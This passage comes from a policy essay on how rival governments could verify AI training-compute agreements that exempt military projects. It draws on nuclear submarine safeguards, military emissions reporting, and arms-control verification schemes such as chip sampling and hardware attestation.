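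Suppose the planner's government builds 300,000 H100-equivalents of exempt capacity in response. The first country sees those plus another 100,000 that it cannot explain, so it builds up to 400,000. The planner's government then prepares for 500,000. Both governments have obeyed every reporting rule, and each has correctly observed that the other's programme is growing. Real governments have budgets and do not match each other this mechanically, but measurement error alone can contribute to a buildup.

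The War on the Rocks article discusses an agreement to prevent such surprises, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. It considers this most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. An exemption for military runs would exclude the runs a rival most wants to be warned about, leaving it with advance notice only of commercial ones.

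Disputes over nuclear submarines are a real example of worst-case readings. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire submarines that run on highly enriched uranium. According to one objection, which the IAEA circulated in 2024, the fuel amounts to 4 tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear devices. That works out at 25 kilograms per device and counts all of the fuel as potential bomb material. China has repeatedly raised AUKUS at the agency's board. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) responds that the claims "falsely imply a compliance issue where none exists".

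A similar argument has begun over South Korea's planned submarines, which would use less enriched fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China's ambassador told the board in November 2026 that all member states should help decide how the IAEA monitors that fuel. The United States answered that the agency already has authority to negotiate. Both governments had announced their submarine programmes, so announcing a programme does not end suspicion, but it does let critics discuss a known project and an estimated quantity of uranium.

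### Submarine fuel under nuclear safeguards

The rule behind these disputes is paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for inspection agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. The paragraph lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use. InDepthNews says that Italy and Germany, which were themselves to be inspected, were instrumental in adding it during the negotiations of 1970 to 1972.

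When the state notifies the IAEA, it must make clear that the use does not break any earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that none of the material will go into weapons while inspection is suspended. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection, and of any exports. Inspection resumes as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

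The duty to report the total withdrawn from inspection is the most useful feature for verifying compute. Under the same document, inspectors try to detect the diversion of significant quantities to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and they report how much material they cannot account for and how accurate that figure is. A large enough gap is a serious finding even if inspectors don't know what the missing uranium is for, because the state must account for what is under inspection and report the total it has withdrawn. A verifier of compute can't treat a gap this way if the rules let exempt projects go unannounced.

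Nobody yet knows how well paragraph 14 works. No country had concluded an arrangement under it by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to discuss an arrangement under a similar clause in its own agreement, and preliminary discussions began in May 2022. The agency's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that inspectors have since visited a prototype reactor on land, and that in September 2024 they tested a procedure for checking its design while protecting sensitive information.

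Secrecy remains the main difficulty. In Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), the admiral in charge of the Brazilian navy's nuclear programme opposed accepting the IAEA's additional protocol, which would allow wider inspection. He said Brazil could not negotiate over anything that compromised its defence. The negotiators still have time, since *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038. But a developer could complete many training runs in the roughly four and a half years that Brazil and the IAEA have been talking, so a compute rule could not wait for a separate agreement on each project.

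Supporters and critics disagree about how large a gap the paragraph leaves. The AUKUS partners told the IAEA board that the agency would be able to confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material and had no undeclared material or activities (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). The UK government promised in its *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors March 2025* (2025) that the agency would oversee the material throughout the submarines' lives.

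Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, counters that the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the system, with several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium at stake. The partners' promise seems achievable for the amounts that enter and leave a reactor, but it is harder to see how inspectors would confirm where the fuel is while a submarine is at sea for months.

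Exempt compute is harder to account for than uranium in a submarine's reactor. The uranium stays there for years, and inspectors can measure it again when it comes out. A chip can switch from a military model to a commercial one within minutes, and training leaves no substance to measure. Inspectors could therefore learn little from a list of exempt chips about how much exempt training had taken place.

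South Korea also has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs imported fuel. A foreign ministry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. No foreign supplier of AI chips has similar influence over the United States, and China already faces export controls.

The largest difference is that the model agreement is for states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, therefore have no duty under it to report the uranium in their own submarines, and they have never accepted paragraph 14's terms for themselves. In 1967 the United States offered to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear activities except those of direct national security significance, an exemption much closer to those in today's compute laws.

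### Military emissions under climate agreements

Climate reporting is a closer match for most compute rules, because governments can leave out military activity without giving notice. In 1997 American negotiators won a blanket military exemption under the Kyoto Protocol, according to The Conversation's *How the world's militaries hide their huge carbon emissions*. The 2015 Paris Agreement removed the exemption but left reporting voluntary. No government currently has to report its military's emissions, according to the research project Military Emissions Gap.

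Some governments report part of their military emissions anyway. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025), by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, explains that countries can enter military fuel under two categories labelled "non-specified". Only six countries were rated "fair" for how accessible their data were in 2025. CEOBS finds that published figures typically cover bases and the fuel that equipment burns, but leave out equipment manufacture and other supply chains, which account for most of the emissions. It concludes that a global total built from the reported data would not be meaningful.

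Outsiders therefore have to estimate total military emissions, and their estimates vary widely. *Decarbonise the Military* gives a range of 1% to 5% of global emissions, or 0.4 to 2 billion tonnes a year, based on fossil fuel use. Grace Alexander, in a 2025 article for CEOBS, gives 5.5% and warns that it is only an estimate. The figures may differ partly because some include supply chains and others don't, much as compute totals depend on whether a developer counts synthetic data.

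An error that wide would cripple a search for hidden clusters. If exempt compute were known only to be 1% to 5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world balance, it could be anywhere from about 200,000 to 1 million. That range of about 800,000 could conceal eight clusters of 100,000 each. Climate reporting also shows that an exemption can last for decades, since outsiders were still guessing at the exempt emissions 28 years after Kyoto.

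Gaps in military reporting do less damage to climate science than they would to compute verification. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere without asking any government, and its warming effect is the same whether its source is military or civilian. Someone checking compute disclosures is often looking for one particular project, which a good estimate of the world total won't identify. Uncertainty about a rival's secret AI project might also frighten a government into expanding its own, whereas underestimating a rival's military emissions is unlikely to make a government increase its emissions.

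## Accounting for exempt work without exposing it

A government could calm a rival's fears by letting it check that an exempt programme is no larger than claimed, but the check could also give the rival information to use against it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring under an arms agreement must be thorough enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though a deal would have left both better off.

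### Access that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as one of their cases. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, not to hide weapons, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

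A state may also refuse inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. The naval treaties of the period did without inspectors because battleships were hard to hide from spies and newspapers. A government with a small exempt AI programme might similarly want its rival to think the programme is large.

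Coe and Vaynman also work out how much detection an agreement needs. If the parties rely on intelligence alone, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, after which everyone knows about it, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which a cheat stands to lose, G is what a cheat gains from success, k is the cost of trying, and δ is a discount on the future, slightly below 1. Suppose λ is 10%, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.1. Ignoring the discount, the rival needs a 39% chance of detecting an attempt. If the deal were worth twice as much, 14% would be enough. An agreement can therefore survive considerable doubt, especially if both sides value it highly.

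In the 1963 test-ban talks, the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was also about how much doubt to accept. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a nuclear test. Three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of checking the right one, and seven a 14% chance. War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert, and that inspections were also opportunities to spy.

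The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than others, which Vaynman and Volpe, whose work War on the Rocks draws on, explain with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a verifier needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, and it affects how much an inspector might learn by accident. Military and civilian uses of compute are hard to tell apart, and both sectors use it widely. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. A state can reduce the problem by giving exempt work its own chips, so that inspectors in commercial data centres never come near it, but everything in the separate cluster is then sensitive.

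An instrument that measures only what inspectors need can sometimes get around the trade-off. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings. Coe and Vaynman write that the United States devised a sensor for one missile factory that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. A model's weights and code give no similar outward sign of what it will do. But computing leaves measurable traces, and Help Net Security suggests tracking each country's military AI compute much as inspectors track nuclear material.

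### Eight options for one military cluster

Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP, except military ones. One of them then finds an unregistered cluster of 50,000 H100s on land that the other's defence ministry owns. The site draws about 75 megawatts. At 40% utilisation it could perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for six runs at the threshold. The ministry says the cluster is exempt, but a company might be training a commercial model there and using the exemption to hide it.

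The table lists what the ministry's government could offer, roughly from the least intrusive option to the most.

| Option | What it proves | What it reveals | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare total exempt capacity | Nothing alone, but it commits the state to a figure | The programme's size | A statement |
| Cap that capacity | Nothing alone, but any excess becomes a breach | The programme's maximum size | An agreed number and a good count of chips |
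| Declare sites but not uses | Which clusters the state claims as exempt | Locations, and so possible targets | A list that the state keeps up to date |
| Managed access | The number and type of chips | Layout, staffing and some equipment | Agreed procedures and escorted inspectors |
| Sealed records | That nobody changed the records later | Very little until someone opens them | Logging software and rules for opening the logs |
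| Power and network measurements at the boundary | A ceiling on the computing done, and the data going in and out | When the site is busy | Meters that both sides trust |
| Rerunning samples of a workload | That the declared training produced the declared model | Code, data and weights, but only inside a trusted cluster | A computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Attestation by chips or added devices | What the chips ran | As little as a yes or no, if the hardware is secure | Hardware that a state cannot break |

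Most of these options measure computing. Whether work is exempt usually depends on who is doing it, what it is for or what a contract says, so even a very precise measurement may not establish whether an exemption applies.

Suppose a verifier finds an unregistered cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents in a country whose government has declared 200,000 of exempt capacity. If the verifier has found 120,000 in unregistered clusters overall, they could all be exempt. If it has found 250,000, either the declared total was false or at least 50,000 belong to undeclared projects, but the verifier can't tell which clusters those are. A cap of 200,000 would make the excess a breach whatever the chips were used for. The count has to be accurate, though. In a country with 1 million H100-equivalents, a 5% error is 50,000, as large as the whole cluster.

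A site list is the least intrusive option that can show whether work at a particular place is exempt or undeclared. A cluster that isn't on the list is undeclared. But the government may not want to give a rival a list of targets, and it might add a cluster only after the verifier has found it.

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data, could deal with both problems. Anyone who has the data can calculate the code again, but working back from the code to the data is practically impossible, and changing the data changes the code. For each site, the government would hash the location and chip count together with a long random number, so that the verifier couldn't test guesses, and hand over only the code. When the verifier found the 50,000 chips, the government would have to produce the entry behind one of the codes or admit that the site was never listed. The verifier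 would learn how many exempt sites there were, but not where the others were.

The government could still put a commercial training run in a listed building. Under managed access, escorted inspectors could confirm that the site held 50,000 chips and not 80,000, with sensitive equipment covered. But someone would have to read the contract to check what the chips were being used for. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle see everything and report only whether the state was complying, which would avoid the trade-off. However, both states would have to trust this third party, and a defence ministry would let very few people read a classified contract.

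Sealed records would delay the disclosure of exempt work. The ministry would log how many chip-hours each project used and give the verifier a hash of the log every month. It would open the log after five years, when the models were obsolete, or sooner if a dispute arose. Checking the log against the hashes would show whether anyone had changed it, but not whether the original entries were true. An electricity meter would catch some crude lies, such as busy chips logged as idle.

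Measuring network traffic at the boundary might expose a commercial service, because a model with millions of outside users sends and receives data constantly, but it would not expose a commercial training run, which needs little outside traffic once the data are in the building. War on the Rocks warns that even aggregate measurements could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) similarly argues that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because states can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

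Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit on the connections between chips, which would help if the ministry said it was only running finished models. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast links among themselves but very slow links to everything else. The 50,000 chips would form about 390 groups, and one group working alone could perform only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. The slow links could carry the text a model produces, which is very little data, but sharing updates to a model with 10^12 parameters could mean sending about 2 terabytes, which would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Inspectors would not need to see any code. However, low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo keep improving, so engineers would have to test the limit regularly.

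Rerunning and attestation come closest to showing what the chips computed. They could establish that a run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but not that an army ordered it. Attestation might still support an exemption by proving that a model's weights never leave the cluster in readable form. Where an exemption requires exclusively military use, as in Europe, proof that no outside customer has a copy would be useful but not conclusive, because a company could still use the model on site or serve customers from there.

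Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule restricting military models could be written in terms of training data, such as information about weapons. A confidential test for such data might also support a claim that a model is exempt, but a company could pass by adding some weapons data to a commercial model's training set.

### Sampling chips and rerunning training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the most influential early design for checking what chips computed. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and saves a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in different weights just beforehand. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the weights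 at intervals. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one.

To test a transcript, inspectors load one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. The result only has to be close to the saved copy, because the hardware introduces small random differences. The inspectors repeat just a few stretches, since repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. They do this on a cluster that both sides have checked and that is not connected to outside networks. The inspectors learn whether the test succeeded but never see the data or the weights.

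The inspectors can check a surprisingly small number of chips. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula reduces to

chips to inspect per year = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − qw)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, and w is the chance that a participating chip has saved a relevant hash. A run of 10^26 FLOP over a year needs at least 3,170 H100s, or 6.3% of the military cluster. With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, w is 95%. Inspecting about 37 of the 50,000 chips a year would then give a 90% chance of success. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the number rises to about 380. A snapshot is incriminating only if the run has already passed the legal limit, so these figures apply to runs that reach twice the limit.

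Shavit estimated that it would take around 230 inspectors to check 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

Parts of the scheme might also suit a defence ministry. Foreign inspectors would not have to enter the building, since the ministry could remove the storage drives from the chosen servers and send the servers to a neutral site. If the cluster had no outside connection, the chips could keep the hashes in their own memory. But the ministry would still have to bring classified data and weights to the trusted cluster, which a rival had helped to set up, and I expect many ministries would refuse to do that.

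Forgery is the main technical weakness. Researchers have found ways to fake the transcripts in an earlier version of this method, and a cheat here would know the true transcript and might spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Making developers hash their data and settings before a run starts would help, but that doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.

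Shavit also accepted that some chips would have to stay outside the system, because inspectors cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. The guarantee then covers only chips whose owners let the verifier monitor them. If the ministry withholds its 50,000 chips, the scheme can clear the country's other chips but provides no evidence about the ministry's. The scheme would still be useful, because a company that wanted to hide a large run would need the ministry's help.

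### Devices beside the chips and features inside them

Baker and colleagues build on Shavit's scheme and try to avoid depending on any one technique. Three of their six layers of verification are technical. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure power use, temperature and similar signals. The third technical layer uses security features inside the chips. The verifier would compare the evidence from all three with what the operator declared.

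With sensors, the comparison is a form of bookkeeping. One version calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The military cluster has 108 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Suppose the ministry declares 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of work without saying what it was for. If the best achievable utilisation is 50%, that work accounts for 83 million chip-hours, and the remaining 25 million could perform another 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, over four times the EU threshold. If the best achievable utilisation is 40%, the declared work accounts for 104 million chip-hours and almost none are left. An honest ministry could therefore appear to be hiding work if the verifier assumes a higher efficiency than the ministry achieves. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators to reach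 the assumed efficiency, but a ministry is unlikely to want a rival's engineers tuning its classified software.

Security features inside the chips could be more precise. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and the chip can then use a secret key to sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler use: verifying a chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds to servers at known places. The ministry could use this to show that its chips had stayed at a listed site.

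Such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A defence ministry has far more resources than a student, and unlimited physical access to its own chips. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing the cluster's 50,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion.

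Separate devices are easier to secure and could be fitted to existing chips. The ministry would worry that they contained hidden transmitters, so Baker and colleagues propose simple public designs that both sides vet. Each side would scan the devices and take some apart. One proposed design, called a FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip in an enclosure that may destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. Armed forces may be reluctant to install something that can destroy their computers. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the FlexHEG could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

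All these methods are for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues note that much smaller models may be enough for narrow military applications, so even a perfect system would leave much military AI unexamined.

### How ready the tools are

Harack and colleagues argue that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, including agreements to pool resources, which are fairly easy to check. They rate rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Their plan for data centres would install narrow-purpose verification devices and create a shared data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential computations. It also covers military computing, so it does not depend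 on an exemption.

Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They treat large AI projects as state-backed and expect governments to try to cheat. Where the technology isn't ready, they would rely on more access instead, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff and could question them would make a secret training run extremely difficult. That seems plausible for a commercial laboratory. At an exempt site, though, the government is trying to avoid greater access, so access cannot make up for missing technology.

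An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks is more doubtful. It calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and that the evidence of compliance is technically separate from everything else. It says that whether anyone can achieve this against another state "remains conjecture". Harack and colleagues also consider rules on data centre computing unverifiable with what exists now, so the two differ mainly over how confident to be about the next few years. Nobody has yet tested a complete system against a determined government.

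Some components are already in use. Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's contributions. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those parties were cooperating, so the pilot was a much easier test than a ministry trying to deceive a rival would be. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues still recommended that the US government develop verification technology faster, which suggests that the five years of serious effort have not really begun.

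For the military cluster, a government could therefore already offer a declared total, a cap, a hashed site list, sealed logs and a visit to count chips. Rerunning classified training or relying on the chips' own certificates would have to wait for new hardware.

### What governments might accept

Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly which of these checks it would accept on its own military computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the two countries, that would track chips and verify how their owners use them, but the proposal comes from outside government.

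American legislation has concentrated on companies. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These reports could help American officials understand what companies are doing, but would not by themselves reassure another country about American military projects.

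Governments may also change their positions once they consider having inspectors in their own buildings. Early in the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman report that US officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal because it would have exposed American stealth technology and industrial processes to Soviet spies. Soviet leaders became more open to inspections after concluding that their military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. They agreed to inspections narrower than the original American proposal but still highly intrusive.
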